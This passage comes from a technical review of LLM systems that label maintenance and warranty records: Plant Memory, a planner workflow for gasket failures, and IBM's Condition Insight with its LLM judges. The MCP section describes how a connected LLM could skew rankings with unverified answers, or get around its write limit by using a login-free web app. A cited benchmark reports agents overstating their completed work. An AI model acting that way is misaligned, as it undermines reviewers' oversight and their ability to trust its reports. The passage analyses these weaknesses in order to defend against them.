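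The agreement formula is less cautious than the rest of the policy. In the bearing wear case, the rules had no words to support their answer and assumed the most common fault. The LLM may have done the same. Their agreement still raises the confidence from 0.55 to 0.93, higher than for a component that appears in both the text and the list of issued parts. Almost all of the rise comes from the LLM's stated confidence, which is much more reliable in some LLMs than in others. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' labels with GPT-5's on real maintenance logs. OpenAI's o3 scored an F1 of 0.91 on its high-confidence labels and 0.50 on its low-confidence ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored only 0.64 on its high-confidence labels. Plant Memory works with many LLMs, so 0.93 might not mean the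 same thing after a plant switches models. A safer formula would cap the confidence of any value that the rules had only assumed.

Raj first tried a more permissive policy that let the LLM override the rules. The LLM took the label "preventive" literally and classed real wear failures as planned work, which removed 99 failures from the data. The system's accuracy on diagnostic questions fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. Under the final policy, the LLM cannot reclassify a failure as planned work if the rules have found a component or a symptom.

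Two readers can disagree without either having made a mistake. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) found that both people and LLMs disagreed about whether erratic driving counted as suspected intoxication or as a traffic violation, because the category lacked a clear rule. In maintenance records, a jammed bearing could cause the same trouble if the vocabulary did not specify whether it counted as wear. Correcting such facts one at a time would waste effort until someone had settled the definition.

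### What people have to review

The review queue lists proposed facts, lowest confidence first, and shows the source words for each. A reviewer can verify, correct or reject a fact. They can also verify all facts above a chosen confidence level at once, and the system logs each bulk verification.

The reported coverage figures imply that the rules extracted roughly 1,900 facts from the 400 test orders. At 15 seconds each, one person could check them all in about eight hours. A site with 50,000 work orders a year would have over 200,000 facts to check and would presumably rely heavily on bulk verification. With a threshold of 0.90, the assumed bearing wear from the table would pass without anyone reading it. Conflicts alone can also create a lot of review work. *QuanReview* (2026) describes a tool that merges human and LLM readings of documents field by field and sent reviewers an average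 of 5.4 conflicts per reviewed document. Reviewers combined fields from both readings in 82.7% of the outcomes they decided, so neither reading was reliable enough to accept every time.

People also tend to accept what a system suggests, which is known as automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions they had been given. They marked fewer figures as wrong when they also had to type in the right value. Plant Memory avoids part of this problem by letting a reviewer reject a fact without supplying another. An experienced technician should also know the definitions better than an online worker. But a wrong failure mode is more like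 a definition error than a swapped digit, so showing the source words may not be enough for a reviewer in a hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

The system is also designed to collect knowledge missing from the records. If an asset has had the same failure at least twice and fewer than half of those events have a verified or confident cause, the software writes a question about what usually causes the failure and how to confirm it. It also suggests who should answer, choosing the technician who most often worked on the orders for those failures. The answer becomes a proposed fact about the asset. Raj has not studied whether technicians would take part, and calls this the main operational risk.

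### Adding terms to the vocabulary

The vocabulary has 26 components, 20 failure modes, 13 root causes, 10 actions and 9 symptoms, but a plant will eventually have a fault that these terms do not cover. In the test data, a conveyor starts to leak gearbox oil because of a choked breather (a small, blocked vent). The vocabulary contains neither this failure mode nor this cause. The rules flagged all seven events involving this leak.

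The software groups phrases it cannot match into proposals and lists the orders that contain them. An engineer can accept a phrase as a new term, make it a synonym of an existing term or reject it. Accepted terms take effect at the next rebuild. The software logs the changes but cannot yet undo them, so an engineer who makes "choked breather" a synonym of the wrong cause has no simple way to correct the mistake.

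In the *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, an LLM wrote lists of actions and failure modes from the records and then applied them without an expert reviewing them first. This was much faster, but later checks found actions that the records did not support and categories with unclear boundaries. For safety-critical records, having an expert approve the terms first seems worth the delay, since one bad term can affect hundreds of records.

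### What a connected LLM may write

Engineers can query the facts through a web application or through a general LLM connected via MCP. The MCP server gives the LLM 13 tools, including ones that list an asset's history, rank likely causes and fetch the original SAP rows. Only one tool writes data, and it records a technician's answer to an open question, always as a proposed fact. The LLM has no tool for verifying facts or approving terms.

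This limit is in the server's code, which is the right place for it. MCP also lets developers label a tool "read-only", but on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the protocol's maintainers explain that such labels are only hints, because a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. The maintainers advise developers to put guarantees in deterministic controls. The official MCP documentation also requires servers to control access, and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

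A proposed answer can influence results before anyone reviews it. When Plant Memory ranks the causes of a failure, each verified fact counts as 1 and each proposed fact counts as its confidence score. A technician's statement counts as 2.0 once verified and 1.2 while still proposed. Suppose seven of an elevator's 16 bearing failures have verified causes, four of them misalignment and three poor lubrication. Misalignment ranks first with 57%. If a connected LLM then submits "poor lubrication" as a technician's answer, that cause rises to 4.2 points out of 8.2, or 51%, and takes first place. The LLM might have misunderstood the technician, or no technician might have said it.

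The server instructs the LLM to cite work orders and to describe proposed facts as unverified, which would give a careful reader some warning. But Plant Memory does not check whether the LLM's final text follows these instructions. Giving proposed answers no weight until someone verifies them would solve the ranking problem.

An LLM agent that can operate a browser could, in principle, also get around the limit by verifying facts in the web application, which has no login. Without a login, the reviewer's name in the log does not prove who made a decision. A plant would need proper user accounts before it could treat a verified fact as signed off.

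### How the two readers scored

Raj tested the rules on 400 synthetic work orders and the LLM, gpt-oss-120b at a low reasoning setting, on 399 of them. Coverage is the share of events for which the rules gave a value. The last three columns give accuracy over all events, counting a missing value as wrong.

| Field | Rules: coverage | Rules: precision | Rules | LLM alone | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
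| Component | 98.7% | 97.4% | 96.2% | 87.2% | 96.2% |
| Failure mode | 99.1% | 89.6% | 88.9% | 55.4% | 88.9% |
| Root cause | 62.0% | 100% | 62.0% | 46.9% | Not reported |
| Action | 94.8% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Symptom | 60.8% | 98.2% | 59.7% | 53.5% | 61.1% |

The rules never gave a wrong root cause, but they gave none for 38% of failures. Many of the orders for those failures contained no evidence of a cause, and the system leaves the field empty instead of guessing. This is sensible for a safety-critical record, provided that everyone who uses the data knows how much is missing.

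The LLM's weak result on failure modes is probably due in large part to mistaking failures for planned work. It did this with 99 failures, which could account for up to 99 of its roughly 156 errors out of 350. Stating in the prompt that the plant's work types are unreliable might have prevented many of these errors. Even with all 99 right, the LLM would have reached about 84%, much closer to the rules but still below them.

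The LLM was more useful for filling gaps. It added ten actions, eight of them correct, and seven symptoms, five of them correct. Overall, 13 of the 17 additions were correct, which fits the 0.70 cap on their confidence quite well, though 17 cases are too few to be sure. These additions account for the entire gain in the merged column. The table does not measure the benefit of flagging disagreements, because that depends on a person correcting the flagged facts, and nobody has tested that.

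Raj also asked 28 questions of the form "this asset keeps having this failure, so what is the most likely cause?" Plant Memory ranked the right cause first for 23 of them (82.1%) and among its top three for 27. Taking the most common entry in the SAP cause column gave the right answer for 15 (53.6%). This baseline is fairly weak, since a planner who also read the remarks would probably do better. The questions covered only failures with at least four events and a single dominant cause, which makes them easier than many that an engineer would ask.

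In three of its five errors, Plant Memory answered "normal wear" when the main cause was poor lubrication or moisture. In two of these, the most common entry in the cause column, "life over", also pointed to wear. Every cause the rules extracted was correct for its work order, so the errors seem to have occurred because the orders with a recorded cause were not typical of the rest. Asking the technicians might fix this, but reading the text more accurately would not.

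### Why a real plant would probably score lower

Raj could not publish real exports and instead wrote a program that generated work orders with abbreviations, Hindi remarks and wrong work types. The same program generated the correct answers, and Raj wrote the rules, including their abbreviations and synonyms, alongside the program's vocabulary. Raj acknowledges that accuracy will be lower on real records, which will contain abbreviations, languages and local expressions that the rules don't cover. The comparison between the rules and the LLM also used only one model and one prompt.

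The synthetic text favours the rules over the LLM because it contains little of the unfamiliar shorthand that an LLM would probably handle better than a fixed table. Raj also designed the merge policy after seeing the LLM's results on these orders, and tested it on the same orders. Running the generator again would provide new orders for testing the policy, but the text would be no more realistic.

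Studies of real records suggest the ranking could change. *Large Language Models for Failure Mode Classification* (Stewart, Hodkiewicz and Li, 2023) compared models on 62 work-order phrases that experts had labelled with failure modes from ISO 14224, the standard that Plant Memory's vocabulary also follows. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 0.46, while a small classifier trained on 502 examples scored 0.60. GPT-3.5 scored 0.81 after fine-tuning on the same examples.

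In the wind-turbine study, GPT-5.4 read 16,316 real work orders with no rules applied first. One of the researchers checked a sample of 800 and approved 87.7% of the specific failure modes. That figure is not directly comparable with the 88.9% for Plant Memory's rules, because it excludes records for which the LLM gave no specific failure mode, and because the researcher could see each label while judging it. Still, the result shows that a newer LLM can read real maintenance text far better than 55.4% suggests. But the researcher approved only 64.9% of the maintenance types the LLM had changed, so deciding whether a job was preventive or corrective remained difficult even for a much stronger model.

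Raj suggests testing Plant Memory on 50 to 100 hand-labelled orders from a real plant. With 100 orders, an accuracy near 89% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. A test of that size could detect a large drop in accuracy on unfamiliar text, but probably couldn't settle whether the rules or a good LLM were more accurate if they scored within a few points of each other.

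## A planner that finds the failed component in vehicle warranty text

Plant Memory's steps are fixed. In *Agentic Systems for Failure Attribution and Root Cause Analysis*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Wang (2026) instead used an LLM planner to choose each next step based on the results so far. The data are warranty claims from vehicle workshops. Wang does not name the LLM.

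### Gasket failures filed as engine exchanges

A warranty claim records what the workshop replaced, which may not be the part that failed first. The cylinder head gasket, for example, seals the joint between the engine block and the cylinder head. If it leaks, the engine can lose coolant and suffer so much damage that the workshop replaces the whole engine. The claim then reads "engine exchange", which is accurate, but a quality team counting gasket failures would miss this one.

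One senior engineer spent about eight hours identifying 357 claims as gasket failures, 232 confirmed and 125 likely. The warranty system had filed all 357 as engine exchanges. Wang also used a mixed set of 628 engine exchanges, which contains 333 of the engineer's 357 claims and 295 that count as negative. No second reviewer checked the labels and nobody physically inspected the failed engines, so the labels depend on one person's reading of the records.

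The workflow reads text written during and after the repair. This is acceptable for quality follow-up, which takes place after the repair, but it would be a mistake in a system for ordering parts in advance, as the GE study showed.

### One general LLM in seven roles

The workflow keeps a shared file for each claim, which starts with the repair text and the list of parts used. The planner sees a short summary of this file and picks one of six steps:

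| Step | What it adds to the file |
| --- | --- |
| Text normaliser | Clear technical wording in place of abbreviations and mixed languages |
| Signal extractor | Symptoms, stated failures, repair actions, resulting damage and components |
| Hypothesis builder | Up to three possible failures, each with evidence and a score |
| Critic | Warnings, for instance about a repair action mistaken for a failure |
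| Mapper | Candidate labels from the permitted list |
| Final judge | One label or "unknown", with a confidence and a reason |

The planner has little freedom. Fixed rules prevent it from running the mapper before there is a hypothesis, or the final judge before there are candidate labels. Its main decision is whether to call the critic, and it is prompted not to skip that step when engine exchange is a serious candidate and the claim mentions signs such as coolant loss. A fixed workflow with one branch could do almost the same thing.

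The planner and all six steps are prompts to a general LLM, apparently the same one each time. None of them is a specialised model trained for its task. Retrieval is an ordinary search program that compares a claim with earlier ones and scores each as

0.70 × similarity of the parts lists + 0.30 × similarity of the repair texts.

Short entries based on repeated repair patterns and people's reviews of errors supply the domain knowledge. Each entry has a label, a description, keywords, reasons not to use the label, and a priority. The software gives the mapper the entries that best match the claim. The gasket entry has keywords such as "coolant loss" and "cylinder head removed", and it lists a leaking water pump or hose that clearly explains the coolant loss as a reason not to use the label.

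The study therefore tests a planner that directs other LLM prompts rather than verifiable modules. Wang did test the signal extractor, and its output exactly matched the reference for 74.8% of component fields and 56.9% of repair actions. But several LLMs produced the reference from the same text, so these figures measure how far LLMs agree, not how often the extractor is right. In the retrieval test, a faster, approximate search found the same closest claim as a full search in 99.4% of cases, but that claim may have involved a different failure.

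### What the engineer sees

In one claim, a vehicle had pressure in its cooling system and was losing coolant. The cooling system passed a pressure test, but a cylinder head gasket test was positive. The workshop removed the cylinder head to assess the damage, then replaced the engine. The workflow returned "gasket" with a confidence of 0.92, with the explanation that the engine replacement was a consequence of the original failure.

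An engineer can open the file for this answer and see the extracted fields, the hypotheses, any warnings and the similar claims. If the label is wrong, the file may show whether the extractor missed the positive test or the mapper failed to use it. The file should make checking easier, but Wang has not yet tested it with engineers.

The way the system ranks claims for engineers is less convincing. It multiplies retrieval similarity, confidence and a score for the claim's impact. If two claims both have a similarity of 0.9 and an impact of 0.8, the one with a confidence of 0.92 gets a priority of 0.66 and the one with a confidence of 0.40 gets 0.29. This ranking helps a team collect clear gasket failures quickly, but it is a poor way to catch mistakes because it puts doubtful answers last, whereas Plant Memory puts them first. Wang also found that some wrong answers had high confidence.

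### How often the workflow found the gasket

Wang ran five versions on the 357 gasket claims:

| Version | Answered "gasket" |
| --- | --- |
| Single request | 29.4% |
| With retrieved claims | 54.9% |
| With the permitted label list | 61.9% |
| Planner workflow without knowledge entries | 79.8% |
| Full planner workflow | 84.3% |

The full workflow found the gasket in 301 claims, compared with 105 for the single request. Answers other than "gasket" or "unknown" fell from 67.2% to 7.6%. As Wang points out, a program that always answered "gasket" would also do well here, because the set contains no other failures.

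The 628 mixed claims are a better test. The full workflow found 315 of the 333 gasket failures but also answered "gasket" for 74 of the 295 negative claims. Many of these 74 claims mention coolant pressure or removal of the cylinder head, much like the signs listed in the gasket entry. The workflow's accuracy was 85.4% and its F1 score 87.3%, compared with 53.0% and 69.3% for always answering "gasket". Wang did not run the single request on the mixed claims, so the study does not show whether the planner workflow is any better at rejecting negative claims.

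The two results are also inconsistent. All 333 gasket failures in the mixed set are among the 357, so a workflow that found 315 of the 333 should have found at least 315 of the 357, not 301. The figures must come from different runs, and perhaps from different versions of the workflow. The discrepancy of at least 14 claims is almost as large as the gain of about 16 claims from the knowledge entries.

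### What caused the improvement

The full workflow gained 54.9 percentage points over the single request, but the label list alone added 32.5. Without the list, an LLM may identify the right part but call it "head gasket", which is not a permitted label. Wang reports that the list sharply reduced invalid answers. It is therefore fairer to judge the planner against the 61.9% that the single request reached with the list, which the full workflow exceeded by 22.4 points. Wang credits planner-guided decomposition with the largest separate gain, but the planner version also uses the label list, so its result doesn't isolate the planner's effect.

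Removing the knowledge entries lowered the score by only 4.5 points, but this doesn't show that domain knowledge matters little, because the prompts contain it too. The final judge's prompt includes a rule to prefer "gasket" to "engine exchange" when a claim mentions overheating, coolant loss or removal of the cylinder head, unless the text clearly identifies the engine itself as the primary failure. That rule largely answers the benchmark question. It is separate from the knowledge entries, so it may well have remained in place when Wang removed them. A single request with the same rule might have scored much higher than 61.9%.

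The rules may also have come from the claims used in the test, because Wang leaves fixed data splits to future work. Retrieval may have a similar problem, because it searched 357 earlier claims, the same number as in the gasket set. If these are the same claims, every case it returned was a gasket failure.

Extra computation is another possible cause. If the planner runs before every step, a simple claim needs about ten LLM calls instead of one. Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that many reported gains from dividing work among LLM agents come from such extra computation. They tested single LLMs and several multi-agent designs on questions that required combining several facts. Each had the same budget of reasoning tokens, the small units of text a model produces while working out an answer. At every budget except the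 smallest, 100 tokens, the single LLM was the best or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% accuracy, compared with 37.6% for a planner with a sequence of workers.

Their theoretical argument applies to warranty claims as well. Let Y be the failed part, C the full claim and M the notes that one step passes to the next. M is made from C, so

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much information one thing gives about another. In other words, the notes cannot reveal more about the failed part than the claim did. If the extractor leaves out the positive gasket test, the final judge may never learn of it, because its instructions forbid it to start the diagnosis again. But the argument assumes that a single LLM makes full use of the claim. With long or cluttered text it may not, and dividing the work can then help. Warranty claims are usually short but messy, so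 either effect could be stronger.

Other results are mixed. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), reasoning models did slightly better as a single agent, while other models did slightly better as multiple agents. The single agent used about four times as many input tokens because its prompt described every role, so dividing the work does not always use more tokens. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a proof that the advantage of multiple agents grows with the number of steps in a task. It also cites a system that completed a million steps without error by treating each one separately. By comparison, labelling a warranty claim takes only five or six steps.

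### A test that would separate the causes

Wang could separate the remaining causes by giving every version the same LLM, label list, rules, knowledge entries and retrieved claims:

| Version | What it adds to the version above |
| --- | --- |
| One request | Starting point |
| One long request, or several with a vote, using as many tokens as the workflow | Computation |
| Separate steps in a fixed order | Dividing the task |
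| Separate steps chosen by the planner | Planning |

Each version should run several times on claims that were not used to write the rules, including engine exchanges with other causes. If the fixed order did as well as the planner, engineers could drop the planner and test a simpler system. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a partly similar comparison at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment. A single agent and a group of agents investigated failed tests using the same data, types of tools and report format.

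The comparison should also include a trained classifier. With 628 labelled claims, a team could train and cross-validate a simple word-frequency model in minutes. With far more data, it could fine-tune a language model. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on about 2 million vehicle warranty claims. That model recommends repairs instead of naming the failed part, and prompting alone was not good enough for the task. Fixed rules could also prepare the evidence before an LLM reads it, as in IBM's system, described in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026).

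### When an LLM grades the workflow

Testing each step also requires a reliable way to mark its output. In *Large Language Model Agents as Prognostics and Health Management Copilots* (2024), Lukens, McCabe and colleagues built a fixed workflow of four agents, all using GPT-3.5. They used 394 equipment failures described on the marketing pages of GE Vernova, an energy company. One agent extracted the warning signs and another extracted the failure. A third received only the equipment type and the warning signs, and wrote ten troubleshooting steps. The fourth received the real failure and judged whether each step would reveal it.

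The extraction agents differed greatly in quality. An expert found that the first had kept all the relevant information in 46 of 50 cases. When the second named one failure, it was correct 92% of the time in a small sample. When it named three or more, it was never exactly right, usually because it had added symptoms or consequences to the real cause. The researchers reviewed 67 cases and replaced the failure labels in 51. If they had measured only the final advice, they might have attributed errors in the labels to the troubleshooting agent.

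By the fourth agent's grading, the advice would have revealed 94.0% of failures without retrieval and 96.0% with similar past cases in the prompt. The average number of steps needed fell from 3.49 to 2.49. An expert then checked the advice for 24 failures. The agent's grading was that the advice would reveal 95.8% of them, but the expert put the figure at only 70.8%, and the two agreed on which step would reveal the failure in just 25% of cases. A gain of two points means little when the grader is that unreliable. A current LLM would probably grade better, but a team would still need an expert to check a sample.

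### Planners in other maintenance work

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of planning on 141 requests about chillers and air-handling units. When a supervising LLM called specialised agents one at a time and saw each result before choosing the next, the best model completed 65% of the tasks. When an LLM planned all the steps in advance, the best result was 46%. Planning in advance took fewer steps, but an early mistake could spoil the later ones. The results support Wang's choice of a planner that decides as it goes, at least with the models of early 2025.

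In the same study, Granite, a model with 8 billion parameters, completed 15 of 20 tasks on sensor data but only 2 of 36 on work orders. Patel and colleagues suggest using small models for sensing and diagnosis and more capable ones for planning. But the work-order tasks involved several steps and often code, so the low score is weak evidence of how a small model would perform if it only had to name the failed part. The researchers also found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed, so the planner's own report is not enough to confirm that a step has run.

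Reviews describe much more ambitious systems than Wang's. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) envisages maintenance agents that choose diagnostic tools, find root causes and schedule repairs. In *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance*, Di Maggio (2025) sees near-term value mainly in agents that provide information and support decisions, because greater autonomy still lacks shared benchmarks and evidence of safety. Di Maggio recommends requiring human approval for high-impact actions, logging which agent passes work to which, and including assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives in proposals such as those to buy spare parts.

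## IBM's Condition Insight: checked evidence before the LLM writes

Wang's workflow gives an LLM the text of each claim and prompts an LLM for nearly every later step, whereas IBM's Condition Insight keeps the original records away from the LLM. Ordinary software condenses an asset's work orders, meter readings, alerts and known failure modes into a structured evidence packet, and an LLM writes a summary from that packet alone. Fixed rules then check the overall condition the LLM assigned to the asset. O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues described the system in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, presented in July 2026 at ACL, a language-processing conference.

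Condition Insight always follows the same steps, so it has no LLM planner. It is a test of a later part of the design, in which an LLM puts results in context for the person responsible. Unlike Plant Memory, which Raj tested on synthetic work orders, Condition Insight has run on live maintenance data.

### From records to an evidence packet

The packet lists the asset's basic details, work orders, meters, alerts and health scores, and the ways it can fail. The work-order part contains counts, categories and summaries of recurring symptoms, repairs and outcomes.

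A meter here is any reading the maintenance system stores periodically, such as a pressure or a total of running hours. For a pressure, the software calculates how many standard deviations each reading lies from the average and flags those beyond a threshold. It also checks for sudden jumps. For running hours, it checks the increase between readings. Suppose a pump's total normally rises by 160 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 5. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the software flags any weekly increase below 145 or above 175 hours. A falling total suggests someone has reset the counter, and a long flat stretch means the pump is idle or the counter is stuck.

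Engineers can test such rules thoroughly, and it is worth doing because the first one can miss extreme values when there are few readings. An extreme reading increases the standard deviation that the software measures it against. Among N readings, none can lie more than (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the average, which is 2.85 for ten readings. With a threshold of 3, the rule could never flag any of ten monthly pressure readings, however extreme the last one was, though the check for sudden jumps might still catch it.

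O'Donncha and colleagues stress that this stage is deterministic. This makes errors easy to reproduce but no less likely. If the software counts "no leak found" as a leak, it will do so every time. They report no error rate for the work-order summaries, even though these are the LLM's only account of what the mechanics wrote.

### What a failure modes and effects analysis supplies

A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table that engineers draw up of the ways in which equipment can fail. According to *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025), industry standards such as IEC 60812 set out both the format of the table and the procedure for filling it in. Two invented rows for the fire-water pump might read:

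| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gland packing | Leakage | Wear | Loss of water pressure | Replace packing |
| Drive-end bearing | Seizure | Lack of grease | Pump stops | Grease and check vibration |

Condition Insight puts the relevant components, failure mechanisms and actions into the packet and instructs the LLM to keep its explanations within them. If the pump's table lists gland packing but no mechanical seal, the LLM should not name a mechanical seal as the cause of a fault.

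The same 2025 paper cites a comparison in which causes inferred from an FMEA were less detailed than those that experts listed, because FMEA tables record only short chains of cause and effect. For example, a table may give "lack of grease" as the cause of a seized bearing without mentioning the blocked pipe that kept the grease out.

An LLM may also have written part of the table. IBM sells a library that covers more than 800 types of equipment and 58,000 components. According to IBM's brochure *Optimize maintenance and asset performance with reliability-centered maintenance powered by watsonx* (2025), experts created the library with help from generative AI. *From Documents to Database* (Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi et al., 2025) describes another IBM system that drafts an FMEA from a company's own technical documents. If such a draft contained an invented failure mechanism and no engineer removed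 it, Condition Insight would treat the mechanism as established knowledge.

### Matching work orders to failure mechanisms

Mechanics rarely use the wording of an FMEA, so the software must match a note like "Seal wpg agn" to "gland packing, leakage". It turns each work-order description and each failure mechanism into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. IBM then uses optimal transport to match the two collections as a whole, rather than matching each work order separately to the nearest mechanism.

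The method comes from the problem of moving piles of earth into holes with the least effort. Here each work order is a pile, each mechanism is a hole, and the effort is the squared distance between their vectors. The solution is a table T that states how much of each pile goes into each hole. The software chooses the T that minimises

C·T − εH(T) + ρ₁KL(T1, w) + ρ₂KL(Tᵀ1, m).

The first term is the total effort. The second favours spreading a pile over several holes, so an ambiguous work order can count towards more than one mechanism. The last two penalise differences between the amounts taken from the work orders and their original weights w, and between the amounts that reach the mechanisms and their weights m.

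The method is "unbalanced" because it can leave earth unmoved and holes unfilled by incurring these penalties. Suppose a pump has two work orders, both about leaks, and its table lists seal wear and bearing wear with equal weight. Ordinary optimal transport would have to send half of the total weight to bearing wear, although neither work order mentions a bearing. The unbalanced version can send nearly all of it to seal wear and incur a penalty.

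If the penalties are high, the software may still assign some leaks to bearing wear. If they are low, it can ignore an irrelevant job such as "painted guard", but it may also ignore a rare, serious fault whose description resembles nothing in the table. It may also mishandle negation, because "crack found" and "no crack found" tend to have similar vectors. O'Donncha and colleagues did not measure how often the matches were right.

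### How far the rules check the summary

The LLM uses the packet to write up to seven insights and up to seven recommendations, and states its confidence. It also labels the asset "normal", "needs attention" or "not enough data". The LLM's instructions give criteria for each label, based on signs such as overdue work orders, emergency repairs, alerts and unusual meter readings.

A separate program applies the same criteria to the packet. When its label differs from the LLM's, the team uses the difference to find reasoning errors and improve the instructions. Since the program already produces a label, the system could display that one. The LLM's label is mainly useful for testing whether the LLM followed its instructions.

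O'Donncha and colleagues write that the system revised or suppressed unsupported conclusions, but they describe only the check on this label in detail. A summary can have the right label and still attribute the problem to the wrong part. A stricter version could require the LLM to cite the packet entry behind each insight, so that a program could check a statement such as "four emergency repairs since May". This would not catch errors in the packet itself. To find those, a reviewer needs the mechanic's original words, like those Plant Memory stores.

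### Raw records, packets and instructions compared

To test the design, the researchers varied what the LLM read and which instructions it received. The plain instructions asked only for an assessment in a fixed format, while the rule-aligned ones added the criteria for each label and limits on the explanations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote the summaries.

| Input | Instructions | Unsupported statements | Specific statements | Agreement with rules | Insights per asset |
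| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw records | Plain | 0.214 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 5.0 |
| Packet: work orders and asset details | Plain | 0.007 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 4.9 |
| Full packet | Plain | 0.003 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 4.9 |
| Packet: work orders and asset details | Rule-aligned | 0.002 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 3.2 |
| Full packet | Rule-aligned | 0.008 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 3.3 |

Replacing the raw records with the full packet, with the same plain instructions, cut unsupported statements from 214 per 1,000 to 3. Nearly all of that reduction came from organising the work orders and asset details. Adding the meters and failure mechanisms made little further difference, and with rule-aligned instructions it coincided with slightly more unsupported statements. Matching by optimal transport therefore seems to contribute little to these scores, though it might still help the LLM name the right cause, which none of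 the columns measures.

The rule-aligned instructions raised agreement with the rules from 0.70 to 0.91. Much of this increase was expected, because the plain instructions named the three labels without defining them, while the rule-aligned ones gave the criteria that the program uses. Agreement also does not measure whether those criteria are good. For example, if a work order mentions a cracked bracket but the asset has no alerts or overdue jobs, the program and the LLM might both label the asset "normal".

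The average number of insights fell from 4.9 to 3.3, although the limit rose from five to seven. Engineers can check a shorter summary more quickly, but nobody examined whether the missing insights were padding or described real problems.

The new instructions had no consistent effect on unsupported statements. With the smaller packet, the rate fell from 7 to 2 per 1,000, but with the full packet it rose from 3 to 8. O'Donncha and colleagues give no margin of error, so both differences could be due to chance. The March preprint, also titled *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, has 0.002 and 0.89 in the last row of its table, but its text and the conference version both have 0.008 and 0.91.

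The researchers report that the packet and the rule-aligned instructions also helped with Mistral-Medium and Llama 4 Maverick, but they do not publish the figures. They also tested IBM's own Granite but do not list it among the models that benefited.

### What the LLM judge could not see

Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, judged which statements were unsupported and which were specific. It scored each statement's support from 1 to 3, and only a 1 counted as unsupported. A 2 means that part of the statement goes beyond the evidence or is weakly justified. For example, if the packet lists three seal leaks and the summary attributes them to a misaligned shaft, the judge could give the statement a 2 because the leaks are real. An invented cause like this could easily send a mechanic to the wrong part, so the rate of 8 per 1,000 may leave out some of the errors that matter most.

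A further problem with the comparison is that O'Donncha and colleagues do not explain how they judged summaries written from raw records. The judge's prompt has a place for the packet but none for raw records. If the judge compared these summaries with the packet, it would have marked as unsupported any true statement that the packet lacked. Specificity scores would also have been lower, because a top score requires a reference to evidence in the packet. Some of the drop from 214 to 3 could therefore come from the scoring. An engineer could estimate how much by checking a sample of both kinds of summary against the original records.

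A judge that reads only the packet also cannot detect mistakes in the packet. If the software turns "no crk fnd" into one reported crack, the LLM will write that the pump had a crack, and the judge will rate the statement as fully supported. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) show in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a better judge would not solve this. They tested three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. In one test of whether sources support claims, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance.

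IBM could show the judge only the few original work orders behind each insight. In the same study, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source reached 98% of the recall they had with all of it.

The judge can also be a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested one. On text closely based on its source, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. Engineers could test such a model as a verifiable module. But theirs was barely better than chance on news summaries, which paraphrase their sources, as Condition Insight's output does.

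Revising text based on feedback from a poorly informed judge can make it worse. In an instruction-following test, a model revised its answers using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling it to revise raised the share to 87%. Condition Insight's prompt has an optional slot for feedback, so IBM should be careful about what goes into it.

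O'Donncha and colleagues repeated their audit with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It gave higher scores for support and specificity, but the comparisons went in the same direction. This is only mildly reassuring, because both judges used the same prompt and would have missed the same errors in the packet. Judges also tend to share mistakes for other reasons. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that taking the majority of five verdicts per case from one small model raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

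The researchers did not compare either judge with human raters. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 and human raters gave almost the same average score for how well the sources supported the answers, 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2. But they agreed only moderately on individual answers (kappa 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For correctness, kappa was 0.14, and GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than the human raters did. An LLM judge's average score can therefore be about right even when its judgments of individual statements are unreliable.

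A person can also check a sample of the judge's decisions. Zhou and Patel had an LLM judge whether their planner had completed each task on the chiller data. For the tasks the LLM passed, they then checked whether the planner had called the right functions with the right inputs.

None of the measures would reveal an important omission. The judge scores completeness by counting the items, so a summary that left out a cracked bracket but listed seven well-supported trivial points would get full marks. To measure omissions, engineers would have to read the original records for a sample of assets, list the important problems, and count how many appear in the summaries.

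### About 1,500 assets at 14 sites

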